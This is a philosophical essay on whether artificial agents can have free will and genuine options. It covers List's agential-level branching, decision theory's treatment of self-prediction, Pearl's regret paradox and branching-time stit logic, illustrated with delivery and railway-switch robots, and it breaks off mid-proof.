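List's general version uses a function, σ, that assigns an agential state to every physical state. An agential state is the state of an agent and its surroundings as a theory of agency would describe it. The physical state fixes the agential state, so the agent has no non-physical component, but several physical states can share one agential state. A level is deterministic if any two histories that agree up to some time also agree from then on. The robot's physical histories, (m₁, m₃) and (m₂, m₄), differ from the start, so the physical level is deterministic. Applying σ to them gives (fork, left)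 and (fork, right), which agree at first and then differ, so the agential level is not deterministic. Both turns are therefore "agentially possible" at the fork, though each hardware state physically allows only one.

The mathematics is not in doubt, but grouping states doesn't always produce a branch. If σ had grouped m₁ only with other states that lead left, the robot's agential history would be as fixed as its physical one. So we need a reason to group the states one way rather than another. List thinks the grouping should come from our best theory of how agents behave, and that this theory has to give them options.

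### What decision theory presupposes

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, uses decision trees to argue that choice is open at the level of the agent. Anyone who draws a decision tree assumes what he calls the openness of choices, meaning that the agent's path up to a choice point can continue in several ways that are all possible for the agent, and the agent will take one of them.

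He treats each complete path through the tree as a possible world. At a given choice point, one path is accessible from another if the two are identical up to that point. Something is possible there if it is true on at least one accessible path, and necessary if it is true on all of them. Suppose the robot will pass two forks, so that there are four paths, LL, LR, RL and RR. At the first fork, all four are accessible. Once the robot has gone left, only LL and LR are, so it can no longer finish on RR. If LR is the quickest route, it is the rational path according to decision theory, but LL is still accessible at the second fork, so taking it would be irrational but possible.

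List argues that if only one path were possible from the outset, there would be no point in calling it rational. Advice to choose the best option is trivial when there is only one. If the theory also counted options that only seem possible, its recommendation might be something the agent can't do. Decision theory would become a way to find the one real option among several apparent ones, and it isn't taught that way.

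List makes a similar argument about explaining what people actually do. Economists record what somebody takes from each of several menus, such as the apple when there is an apple and a banana, or the banana when there is a banana and a coconut. If the options are real, an experimenter can put out the fruit and watch. If all but one are illusory, the menu exists only in somebody's beliefs, and economists would have to find out those beliefs before they could record a choice. List thinks it is circular to define an option as something another person would have taken in the same situation. If Alice takes the apple and Bob takes the banana, they are in the same situation because they have the same options.

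List concludes that free choice is indispensable to our best explanations of behaviour, so we should provisionally accept it as real, just as scientists accept gravity and the Higgs boson without observing them directly. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that free will is essential to rational decision-making but calls it an illusion. List thinks it is inconsistent to be a realist about gravity but not about choice.

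But McCarthy and Hayes's "can" offers another way to define an agent's options. Turning right is an option for a robot if a "right" signal on its output line would make it turn right. An engineer can check this without knowing anyone's beliefs or comparing the robot with another agent. Even a deterministic program usually has several options in this sense, so ranking them isn't trivial. Decision theory clearly needs more than one option in its models, but it is less clear that those options must be possible in List's stronger sense.

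### Three conditions for an AI system

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the same approach to machines. An AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one course of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** those belief-like and goal-like states make the difference to what it does. (Whether high-level states can really be causes is a dispute of its own.)

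The test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see the system this way. List takes this from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining something by attributing beliefs and goals to it. For Dennett, anything we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an agent by definition. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

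List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, argues that a large language model may need to represent the world accurately in order to predict text well. He is replying to critics who say that such models have no beliefs and merely produce text that is a good statistical fit for the prompt. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. Their finding is decent evidence that these models have representations, but weaker evidence that they have goals.

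He thinks that agency comes with options. If we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we assume that it could have stopped. That seems right, but an accident investigator might mean by that only that the brakes worked and would have responded to a signal.

### A chess program and a Minecraft agent

McCarthy said that a chess program has a simple kind of free will because it compares its options, but List disagrees. He points out that we can also describe the program as a machine whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. This description mentions no goals or options and seems to explain the moves equally well. List would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser is clearly better than not doing so, which rules out the chess program and the thermostat. A system could still qualify if it is so complex that explaining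 it without agency is practically infeasible. The first version of List's paper (2024) was stricter, requiring that treating the system as an agent be indispensable.

The reason for excluding the chess program is weak. There are far too many positions for anyone to write the program's rule out as a table, so in practice we would have to state it as something like "go to the position with the highest score", which brings back the goal and the comparison. List acknowledges in a footnote that somebody might argue this. If the table only has to exist in principle, then one exists for every deterministic program with a finite memory, and no such program has free will. So the line between a chess program and a more impressive agent depends on how hard it is for people to explain the system's behaviour without mentioning choices. That is a matter of degree, and List accepts that judgments of free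 will may be too.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some artificial agents already have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how Voyager sets itself tasks, evaluates its own performance and keeps a library of skills, which it refines through experiments of its own choosing. Martela's other example is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela found that both meet all three conditions. He thinks the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He doesn't claim that functional free will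 involves consciousness or any power to alter physical causal chains.

The case for Voyager is reasonable. If it makes a stone pickaxe and then looks for iron, "It is trying to make a better pickaxe" explains its behaviour, while a record of the language model's arithmetic would not help. But calling the goal-based explanation the "only viable" one seems too strong. An engineer could explain much of what Voyager does at a level between goals and arithmetic, by describing its prompts, its stored code and the feedback it gets from the game. Martela argues from cases and doesn't test how well these rival explanations predict Voyager's behaviour. Spitenik illustrates the conditions but isn't evidence that any machine meets them.

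List's own claim is more cautious, since he sets out criteria without asserting that any current system satisfies them. He also dislikes the label "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser version of some physical kind of free will. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

### What makes a branch a choice

Grouping physical states also leaves several futures possible for things that make no choices. "Somebody is shaking a die" fits many physical states, which together lead to all six results. A description of today's weather by temperature and pressure likewise fits some physical states that lead to sun and others that lead to rain. List agrees that neither the die nor the weather has free will. The best explanations of the weather describe how its state changes, perhaps with some randomness, and do not involve goals or options. List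 and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, add that a free agent must intentionally endorse what it does, rather than just pick it indeterministically.

Requiring an agent to endorse its choice excludes dice, but endorsement and branching are hard to combine in a program. When the robot's two routes are equally quick, both turns are open, but the clock determines which one it takes, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Suppose instead that the robot estimates that left is quicker. The program then goes left whatever the clock shows. The robot has a reason for its turn, but every hardware state that fits the description "at the fork, with left looking quicker" leads left, so the history no longer branches. We can still draw a right-hand branch in the decision tree, but that branch doesn't come from grouping the hardware states.

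List would presumably say that the worse option is still possible. He doesn't drink alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order, but he holds that he could order an alcoholic drink. He takes the same view of Martin Luther, who, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, reportedly said that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. This is plausible for human beings, who do sometimes act against their firm preferences. A well-tested program may never do so. If it does, because of a hardware fault, for example, then whatever makes it take the worse option is not one of its reasons. This is van Inwagen's problem about Jane and the pulse in her brain, now arising at the level of the agent.

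A looser grouping works better if it describes the robot only by where it is and which turns it has already taken, as a point in a decision tree does. This description covers some hardware states in which the robot will calculate that the left route is quicker and others in which it will calculate that the right route is. The history therefore branches again, and this time the robot's own comparison selects the branch. This may be the best version of List's view for artificial agents. But when we say the robot could have gone right, we are then talking about a robot with different information or different goals.

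### Whether the openness is only ignored detail

The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks the whole approach is a sleight of hand. In *Once more* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he considers somebody choosing a flavour at an ice-cream counter. That person is in exactly one physical state, which has one future, apart from some quantum randomness, which Coyne thinks gives nobody any agency. The branches in List's diagrams belong to different physical states. Likewise, if our robot went left, it was in m₁, and no robot in m₁ goes right. Coyne sometimes writes as if the grouped states were one configuration of the universe with several possible pasts, whereas in List's model they are different configurations, but his main objection doesn't depend on this.

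Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model that includes both levels. Once he adds physical determinism, doing otherwise becomes impossible for the agent as well. We can see roughly how this works with the robot. If m₁ and m₂ are equally likely, then

P(right | fork) = 0.5, but P(right | fork, m₁) = 0

*Compatibilist libertarianism* also argues, using an example called the atomic slit case, that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent.

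List would not accept the second probability as a guide to what the robot could do, because it brings a hardware state into a question about agency. In the debate *Free Will* (List, Caruso and Clark, 2020), he says that it makes sense to ask whether the world is deterministic only at a given level, not "as such". Universities do not appear in particle physics, but nobody concludes from this that they do not exist. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015), which sets out the formal theory of levels, adds that patterns in beliefs and intentions may be real, not just illusions caused by our ignorance of the physical details.

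This seems a good answer to the objection that the openness only reflects our ignorance. An observer who knew every detail of the hardware would still agree that some hardware states that fit the description "at the fork" lead left and others lead right. But the comparison with universities is less helpful than it looks, because a university is still there when we add every atom to our description of it, while the robot's second option disappears when we add its hardware state. List needs a reason to leave that detail out when we ask what this robot could have done on this occasion, and his only reason is that our best explanations of agents leave it out.

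That makes the view depend on what those explanations turn out to be. List accepts this, and says his conclusion would no longer follow if we found a compelling reductionistic or deterministic theory of behaviour that did not refer to choices. We are far from such a theory for human beings. Engineers are much closer to one for programs, since they can have the complete code and can often rerun it to reproduce each step. List could fairly reply that reproducing behaviour is not the same as explaining it. But if better tools did give us a full explanation of Voyager with no mention of goals or options, we would lose our reason for thinking that this grouping of states shows what Voyager can do, even though the grouped states would still branch, because branching depends only on the machine and the grouping.

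It would be odd to say that Voyager had free will until the tools arrived, since nothing in Voyager would have changed. List can say instead that we were mistaken about Voyager all along, because he treats explanations as evidence. But then we can't be very confident that a program has free will when we merely find it too complicated to explain another way.

### Autonomy without responsibility

The philosopher Gregg Caruso, replying to List, concedes that people make choices and that their intentions sometimes have effects, but denies that this makes anybody truly deserving of praise or blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related objection about machines. It argues that List's conditions are necessary for free will but amount only to functional autonomy, the ability to pursue goals flexibly without a human stepping in. Robust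 free will, it argues, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values, and this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, which no current AI system has. The paper warns that if we call mere autonomy free will, developers will be able to escape blame by saying that the system decided.

List's paper already answers much of this. He holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, so a developer can't argue from "the system chose freely" to "the system is to blame". The Sharif philosophers also draw on Robert Kane's view that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. List thinks such demands would rule out human free will too, since nobody controls everything that shaped their character. He treats consciousness as a separate matter, because observers can check his three conditions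 from the outside. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* wrongly accuses him of treating high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power, when his condition of causal control requires the opposite.

The critics have a stronger case against the term "free will". They cite experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious, so a developer who says a product has free will is likely to mislead the public, whatever List means by the term. But their extra requirement, that an agent be able to revise its ultimate goals, doesn't make a choice any more open. A deterministic program could revise its ultimate goals by a deterministic procedure, and we could then ask whether it might have revised them differently, just as we asked whether the robot could have turned right.

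## Choice as what the agent does not yet know

List's view depends on which description of an agent gives the best explanation, but a simpler view depends only on the agent's own beliefs. On this view, a delivery robot at a fork has two options as long as it has no settled belief about which way it will go, even if an engineer with a copy of its program already knows. The turn is undetermined for the robot, which on this view is enough for it to deliberate.

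### Deliberation and prediction

Isaac Levi summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of one or zero, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis implies that while the robot is deciding, it can't be certain that it will go left, and the strong thesis implies that it can't think going left is 70% likely either.

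Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis and rewords the weak one. A deliberating agent can be certain that it will take exactly one of its options, but it must treat each of them as a serious possibility. Levi says that probabilities for its own options are useless to the agent and cause trouble if it uses them to calculate expected values, but he doesn't say that an agent with such probabilities contradicts itself.

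In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn defends a principle of "no probabilities for acts" in decision models. On this view, an agent finds its best option by asking what each option would lead to and how good that would be, without considering how likely it is to choose that option. Once a robot has judged that going left is best, it can easily predict that it will go left, but the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. The principle covers only the acts the agent is now choosing between. People can still predict what they will order at a restaurant next week, because they can predict the situation in which they will be choosing.

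Rabinowicz argues that an agent can have a conditional probability without having the unconditional ones. The robot can think it has an 80% chance of arriving on time if it goes left and have no view about how likely it is to go left. On this account, an agent that assigns no probabilities to its own acts can still use evidential decision theory, even though the theory's formula divides by the probability of the act.

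### From no probabilities to no causes

Spohn derives a second principle from the first: acts are exogenous, so nothing in the agent's decision model causes them. We can see roughly why by giving the robot a model in which traffic influences its turn. Suppose that it goes left with probability 0.9 if traffic is heavy and 0.2 if traffic is light, and that the two are equally likely. Then

P(left) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

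which is a probability for an act at issue. To avoid it, the robot has to drop either the influence of traffic on its turn or its probability for heavy traffic. It needs to know about the traffic to choose a route, so the influence has to go. Pearl's do-operator also removes the arrows into the act, but Spohn removes them because of what the agent has no use for, and he doesn't need to suppose that anybody intervenes.

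If an act has no causes in the model, it can be evidence only for its own effects. Spohn therefore takes his two principles to express causal decision theory. Levi draws a different lesson from the ban on act probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. If it also has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, then its credence that it will take one box must be

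(0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5

The strong thesis rules out this number. Levi concludes that such cases, as philosophers usually describe them, are not proper decision problems and don't count against the rivals of causal decision theory. The thesis also rules out some credences in ordinary cases. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the thesis, he can have no credence about whether she will worry while he deliberates.

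Spohn accepts that acts have causes. An observer's model of the robot rightly includes the traffic, the map and the program, and in that model the turn may be fully determined. He calls himself a compatibilist because the act is uncaused from the agent's perspective and caused from the observer's. The obvious objection is that the agent's model is just the observer's model with some arrows missing, so the observer's must take precedence.

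Spohn answers that neither perspective is primary. He uses the example of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics. To predict whether somebody will be happy tomorrow, the demon must also know which arrangements of particles amount to happiness, so it needs the concept of happiness. Likewise, Spohn thinks the demon could not understand what people mean by a good reason unless it judged for itself which reasons are good. Human psychologists are in a similar position, because they treat rational choice as an idealisation, as physicists treat frictionless motion, and study how people depart from it. They therefore need to know what rational choice is, which is a question about how people ought to choose.

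This is a good argument that an observer needs the concepts of an agent. It doesn't show that the two perspectives have equal standing on whether the act has causes. An observer can master the norms of choice and then use them to predict the act. A chess player does this when she knows that the opposing program always plays its highest-scoring move. The observer's model then includes everything in the agent's model, plus the causes of the act.

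Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, offers Spohn better support with the example of a car engine. A law that gives the state of the whole engine at each moment would let a mechanic predict everything it does, but would leave out what would happen if somebody turned the camshaft independently of the other parts. Models that treat different parts as free to vary are therefore complementary, and a larger model can lack information that a smaller one contains. Similarly, a law that gives only the robot's actual path doesn't specify where the other turn would have led, which is what the robot needs to know. So the agent's model can be more than an incomplete copy of the observer's. But Ismael says that the variation in all such models is purely hypothetical, and that no variable is ever really cut off from its causes. On this view, people's actions have causes that their own model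 leaves out, which makes it hard to accept Spohn's further claim that people speak the truth, from their own perspective, when they call their actions first causes.

### Betting on one's own act

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a credence is a willingness to bet. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $45, a bet that pays $100 if it rains, their credence in rain is 0.45. Bets on one's own act don't reveal a credence in this way, because an agent can always win such a bet by acting accordingly.

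Spohn argued that the odds do not matter when an agent bets on its own choice. Suppose that going left is worth $4 less to an agent than going right, and that a bet costs $10 and pays $15 if the agent goes left. The net gain of $5 exceeds the $4 loss, so the agent should buy the bet and go left. A similar bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its net gain is only $2, so the agent should refuse it and go right. If the ratio measured the agent's credence that it would go left, the agent should treat both bets alike.

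Levi's version concerns an agent that already prefers to go left. It should be willing to pay up to $100 for a bet that pays $100 if it goes left, since it can go left and get its money back. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will go left. By the weak thesis, going right is then no longer an option. Any agent's only options would be the ones it ought to take, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. List makes a similar complaint about advice to somebody who has only one option. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent has any credence about which option it will take.

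Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. An agent that doubts whether it would follow through might well refuse a bet on which it can at best break even. He compares this agent to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi replies that in his own example the agent chooses the bet and the turn as a single option under its control, so this doubt cannot arise.

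Levi seems right about his own example, but Rabinowicz has a better reply. He grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for its options, because the offer of a bet changes its reasons for acting, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek, to use his own example, is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would lie awake worrying if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. That doesn't show he has no credence about falling asleep when there is no bet. The decision theorist James Joyce likewise thinks the argument shows only that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure.

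Hájek also argues that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing what it will choose, because it may still be working out which option is best. For example, a chess program halfway through its calculations can assign probability 1 to playing whichever move gets the highest score and, from the scores so far, probability 0.7 to that being the knight move. Hájek says that if an ideal agent would see the best option at once, it would have nothing to deliberate about.

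Such an estimate could even be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent might spend less time on options it is unlikely to take, and a chess program could save computing time in this way. Hájek adds that people's credences shift naturally while they deliberate. If he were choosing between two universities and one raised its offer by $10,000, he would think himself more likely to go there before he had made up his mind. The strong thesis also implies that his credence vanishes when he starts to deliberate and reappears when he stops, though he may have learned nothing at either point.

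Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of this disagreement is about words. If credences are by definition dispositions to bet, an agent has none about its present options. But they imagine somebody whose phone assistant forecasts his actions from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the assistant as part of the agent, the agent has credences about what it is going to do. Whether an artificial agent has such credences is an engineering decision, because a designer can include or omit a module that predicts the program's next move. So the strong thesis is not true of every possible agent. The weak thesis is more plausible, since there is no reason for a program to go on evaluating a move it has already ruled out.

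Itzhak Gilboa, who thinks free will is an illusion but that rational decisions need it, agrees with Levi. Hájek lists him among those who would keep credences about options out of decision models. But it isn't clear that the weak thesis requires any illusion. A program that stores no prediction of its own move has no false belief about it. It would have one only if it also believed that its code and memory left both moves physically possible. It can compare the moves without any opinion about that.

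### Why ignorance is not enough

Not knowing how a choice will turn out isn't enough to make it open to someone, because a spectator may not know either and has no choice in the matter. Someone watching a chess program may not know whether it will move the knight or the bishop. The move is undetermined for the spectator, perhaps more so than for the program, which has already calculated some of the scores.

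Huw Price has argued that an agent, from its own point of view, has no evidence about how it will choose. Hájek replies that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, since they remember their past choices and may notice a slight inclination one way. If Hájek is right, ignorance of the coming choice can't be what distinguishes agents from onlookers.

It also seems possible to predict one's own behaviour without deciding anything. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer in whom neuroscientists have implanted a chip that controls thoughts and behaviour. The neuroscientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk around campus at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them, and so predicts the walk. Deciding to go for a walk would also have given the volunteer a view of the future, but one based on reasons for walking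 rather than on evidence that the walk was likely.

The important difference may therefore lie in how an agent comes to know what it will do. The spectator has to wait for evidence of the program's move, but the program doesn't need such evidence because it determines the move by choosing it.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce, Price and Ismael all develop this idea. Joyce follows the philosopher David Velleman, who held that people have "epistemic freedom" about their own actions. A belief should normally fit the evidence one already has. But suppose an agent knows that if it comes to believe it has decided to go left, it will have decided to go left, and that the same holds for right. It may then adopt either belief, whatever evidence it had before, because adopting the belief creates the evidence for it.

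Joyce builds a model of deliberation on this. As the agent compares its options, its confidence that it will decide on left rises when left looks better and falls when right does. Deliberation normally ends when the agent becomes certain of one decision. Its growing confidence helps to bring that decision about, so it isn't wishful thinking, as it would be to grow more confident of good weather because good weather looks better. Joyce agrees with Levi and Spohn that an agent should never treat being likely to do something as a reason to do it. But he thinks agents need beliefs about their own decisions, because those beliefs help to cause what they do.

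Liu and Price argue that this is very close to the position of Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the betting account of credence. Ramsey thought that when we decide whether to do something, we aren't trying to discover the truth, since we can make the answer true or false. He would say that the agent forms an intention and then a belief about what it will do. Joyce counts the belief as part of the intention. Ismael also calls such beliefs knowledge, though of a degenerate kind, because they are self-fulfilling. On all these accounts, an agent can decide without relying on earlier evidence about what it will do.

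In a program, one memory cell could hold both the robot's record of where it is going and the command that turns its wheels. Whether the robot writes "left" or "right" in the cell, the record will be correct. What a spectator writes in a notebook has no effect on which way the robot goes. So this account, unlike an appeal to ignorance, explains why the turn is up to the robot and not the spectator. But the explanation relies on the connection from the cell to the wheels, which is an ordinary causal power.

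A belief can be self-fulfilling without being a decision. The forum discussion *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they can improve may work at it and succeed, while those who think they can't may not try and so fail. Hardly anyone chooses between these beliefs by comparing their results. In Joyce's model, an agent's belief about what it will do counts as a decision because the agent's confidence follows its view of which option is better.

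Epistemic freedom also doesn't answer van Inwagen. The robot would be right whichever word it wrote, but its program and inputs may allow it to write only one. Joyce and Velleman show that the evidence doesn't determine the agent's belief, but something else could still determine it.

Price has tried to explain causation itself from the agent's perspective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he and Peter Menzies hold that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Their "agent probabilities" are calculated as if A came about through a free act with no earlier history. The entry objects that free action alone isn't enough to distinguish causation from mere correlation. For instance, the parent in Papineau's example can choose a school freely even though the choice is correlated with household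 wealth.

### When a leaning is bad news

Pearl's paradox of inevitable regret is a challenge to the view that agents may ignore evidence about what they are going to do, because which way they are leaning seems to matter a great deal in it. Students choose between school A and school B, then all take the same exam. Suppose half the students prefer each school. Of those who choose for themselves, only 20% pass, whichever school they choose. In a separate trial, researchers assign similar students to the schools at random, and 50% pass at each.

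Half of the students assigned to B would have chosen it anyway, so about 20% of them pass. For the whole group to reach 50%, the other half must have a pass rate x such that

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × x = 0.5

so x is 0.8. The same calculation works for school A, which gives these pass rates:

| | At school A | At school B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would choose A | 20% | 80% |
| Students who would choose B | 80% | 20% |

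Pearl suggests that this could happen if school A neglects mathematics, school B neglects history and the examination covers both. Students who choose the school that suits their strengths would then never work on their weaknesses.

Joe is about to choose A when he reads the results. They imply that he would do much better at B, so he leans towards B. But leaning towards B seems to make him a student who would choose B, and those students do better at A. If he treats each new leaning as evidence about which kind of student he is, he will never settle on an option. Tossing a coin would give him a 50% chance of passing, which seems better than anything he can achieve by thinking.

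Pearl argues that Joe should switch to B when he is first about to choose A. Once Joe's reasoning has come full circle, nobody knows what he should do, because the data may no longer apply to him. The students in the study chose without knowing the results, whereas Joe is now choosing partly because of them. If he dismisses the results because he thinks he is special, and the students had the same attitude, the gloomy prediction applies to him. But in that case the researchers, not Joe, can see his fate, and he isn't tormented by it.

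This argument is convincing for Joe, because reading a study can easily change how someone chooses. It is weaker for an agent whose reasoning the study already covered. If researchers tested thousands of slightly different programs, showed each one the same table, and found the same pass rates, the results would still apply to a similar program that had read the table.

For such cases, Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, says that an agent should act only when it has used all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence about what it is likely to do. It should also adjust its leaning gradually. If p is Joe's credence that he is the kind of student who would choose A, his chance of passing is 0.8 − 0.6p at A and 0.2 + 0.6p at B. These are equal when p is 0.5, so his deliberation can come to rest there,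 with a 50% chance of passing at either school. Joyce would let him pick either, though he would have no reason to prefer the one he picked.

Joyce takes his example from Andy Egan. You are thinking of shooting a wicked king, which would be worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you missed, while not shooting is worth 0. You think there is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that would make you miss. Of people with the lesion, 70% shoot, and of those without it, only 10% do. At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But deciding to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion, and would raise its probability to 75%. Your deliberation settles only when you give the lesion a probability of 50%, which makes the expected value of shooting 0.

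An agent can get there in two ways, which Joyce connects with rival views of free will. It can treat its growing inclination to shoot as something that the lesion doesn't restrict. It then keeps its view of how likely the lesion is given each act, and ends up 60% confident that it will shoot. Joyce calls this attitude libertarian, after the philosophers who think that free acts are undetermined. The agent can instead assume that the statistics about people with and without the lesion apply to it too, however strongly inclined it feels, and end up 40% confident that it will shoot. Joyce leans towards this second, compatibilist attitude, but says he has no principled argument against the libertarian one.

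A program that knows how background conditions affect its behaviour does have an argument for the compatibilist attitude, since taking the libertarian attitude would mean ignoring what it knows about itself. But the compatibilist attitude leaves it much less epistemic freedom. Its credence that it will shoot must stay between 10% and 70%, whatever it would like to believe about its decision.

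## Choice as a real fork in time

A choice can be open in a causal model, at the level of the agent, or from the agent's own point of view, even if physics allows only one action. But in *Facing the Future* (2001), the logicians Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu treat an agent as having a choice only if the world itself can continue in more than one way. The agent chooses by ruling out some of those continuations. They acknowledge that this assumes indeterminism, as Wolfl notes in a review of the book. John Horty, who developed much of the logic with Belnap, also works with futures that are all physically possible.

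### Moments and histories

The theory uses a model called branching time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), the logician Saul Kripke sketched it in a letter to Arthur Prior in 1958, and Prior worked it out over the next decade. A moment is the whole universe at an instant. A history is a chain of moments, ordered in time, to which no further moment can be added, so it represents one complete possible course of events. Histories can divide only towards the future, so each moment has exactly one past and may have many futures.

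Belnap, Perloff and Xu insist that these possibilities are objective and don't depend on what anyone knows. A passenger may not know which of two stations her train came from, but it came from only one. They also treat moments as particular events, whereas a "state" is a type of situation that might arise in several ways. This separates them from List, who gets his branches by grouping hardware states. They would presumably say that a robot whose hardware state allowed only a left turn was never at a real fork.

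Belnap and Mitchell Green argued that marking one history as the one that will actually happen would amount to denying indeterminism. The opposing view, that one history is marked in this way, is known as the "thin red line", and Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, regards it as logically consistent but metaphysically disputed. The definitions of agency below work on either view, because they depend on all the histories through a moment, whichever one comes about.

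### What an agent sees to

Suppose a robot is about to set a railway switch. The left line crosses a bridge over a flooded river, and the right line avoids the river. Some time after the robot acts, chance decides whether the bridge holds, and we suppose that nothing earlier fixes the result. Four histories pass through the moment m at which the robot sets the switch:

| History | Switch | Bridge | Train |
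|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | left | holds | arrives safely |
| h₂ | left | collapses | crashes |
| h₃ | right | holds | arrives safely |
| h₄ | right | collapses | arrives safely |

An agent's choice at a moment is a partition of the histories through that moment into groups called cells, with every history in exactly one cell. Each cell is an option. The robot's cells at m are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. The robot can rule out h₃ and h₄ by setting the switch to the left, but it can't pick between h₁ and h₂.

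Whether "the train will go left" is true at m depends on the history, since it is true on h₁ and false on h₃. We therefore evaluate sentences at a moment on a history. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) gives the two basic definitions:

- □φ, "it is settled that φ", is true at m if φ is true at m on every history through m.
- [α]φ, "agent α sees to it that φ", is true at m on h if φ is true at m on every history in the same cell of α's choice as h.

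The second operator is the plain, or Chellas, version of "stit", which is short for "seeing to it that". On h₁, the robot sees to it in this sense that the train goes left, because the train goes left on both h₁ and h₂. But it also sees to it that the river is in flood and that 317 is a prime number, which are true on every history. Horty and Belnap's deliberative stit, from 1995, excludes such cases by requiring that the result was not already settled. *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018) writes it as

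[dstit α]φ = [α]φ ∧ ¬□φ

On h₁, the robot deliberatively sees to it that the train goes left, since it could still have gone right. The robot doesn't see to it that the train arrives safely, even though the train does, because the train crashes on h₂, which is in the same cell. On h₃ and h₄, it does see to it that the train arrives safely. (The word "deliberative" promises too much, since the basic theory doesn't represent beliefs or reasoning at all.)

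The robot can never see to it that the train crashes, because neither of its options guarantees a crash. Müller points out that for an agent to have brought about a result, deliberative stit requires only that the agent could have refrained. It does not require that the agent could have brought about the opposite result, which is how people often understand "could have done otherwise". If the robot sets the switch to the left, it sees to it that it does not see to a safe arrival, which is how the logic represents refraining. So a robot that sets the switch to the right could have done otherwise, even though it could not have guaranteed a crash.

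An older operator, the achievement stit, attributes a present result to an agent's past choice. The choice must have guaranteed that the result would hold at this instant, and it must have been made at a moment when the result was not yet settled. The definition matches clock times across histories, which requires something like Newton's absolute time. Belnap, Perloff and Xu wrote that they use this assumption but don't trust it.

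### Who can choose what

Two rules limit how we may draw the cells. The first is that no agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided. If two histories share a moment later than m, they are undivided at m and must be in the same cell. Without this rule, the model would allow an agent to choose today how a coin will land tomorrow. Since h₁ and h₂ stay together until the bridge holds or collapses, the robot can't choose between them when it sets the switch.

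The second rule is the independence of agents. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) states that any combination of different agents' choices at a moment must be possible. If two robots each have two options, at least one history must pass through each of the four combinations, so neither robot's choice can remove an option the other has at that moment.

Independence is not always realistic. Sergot (2021) gives an example with two agents who each have two possible actions but only three possible joint results, because they can't both perform their second action. The same would be true of two delivery robots at a doorway wide enough for only one. Sergot calls independence a technical requirement that is easy to avoid. Its defenders can keep it by redescribing the options so that each robot chooses only whether to try to go through.

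Independence implies that a programmer can't guarantee that a robot will deliberatively see to an outcome. Suppose she and the robot choose at the same moment, and her choice guarantees that the robot deliberatively sees to it that the train goes left. By independence, her choice is compatible with every option the robot has, so the robot would see to it that the train goes left whichever option it took. But then the train's going left was already settled, and the robot did not deliberatively see to it. Choosing earlier doesn't help, because the programmer can't choose between histories that divide only when the robot chooses. She can guarantee that the train goes left by building a robot with only one option, but then the robot doesn't see to anything about where the train goes.

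### One history, no agency

If only one history passes through a moment, no agent deliberatively sees to anything there. The proof is short:

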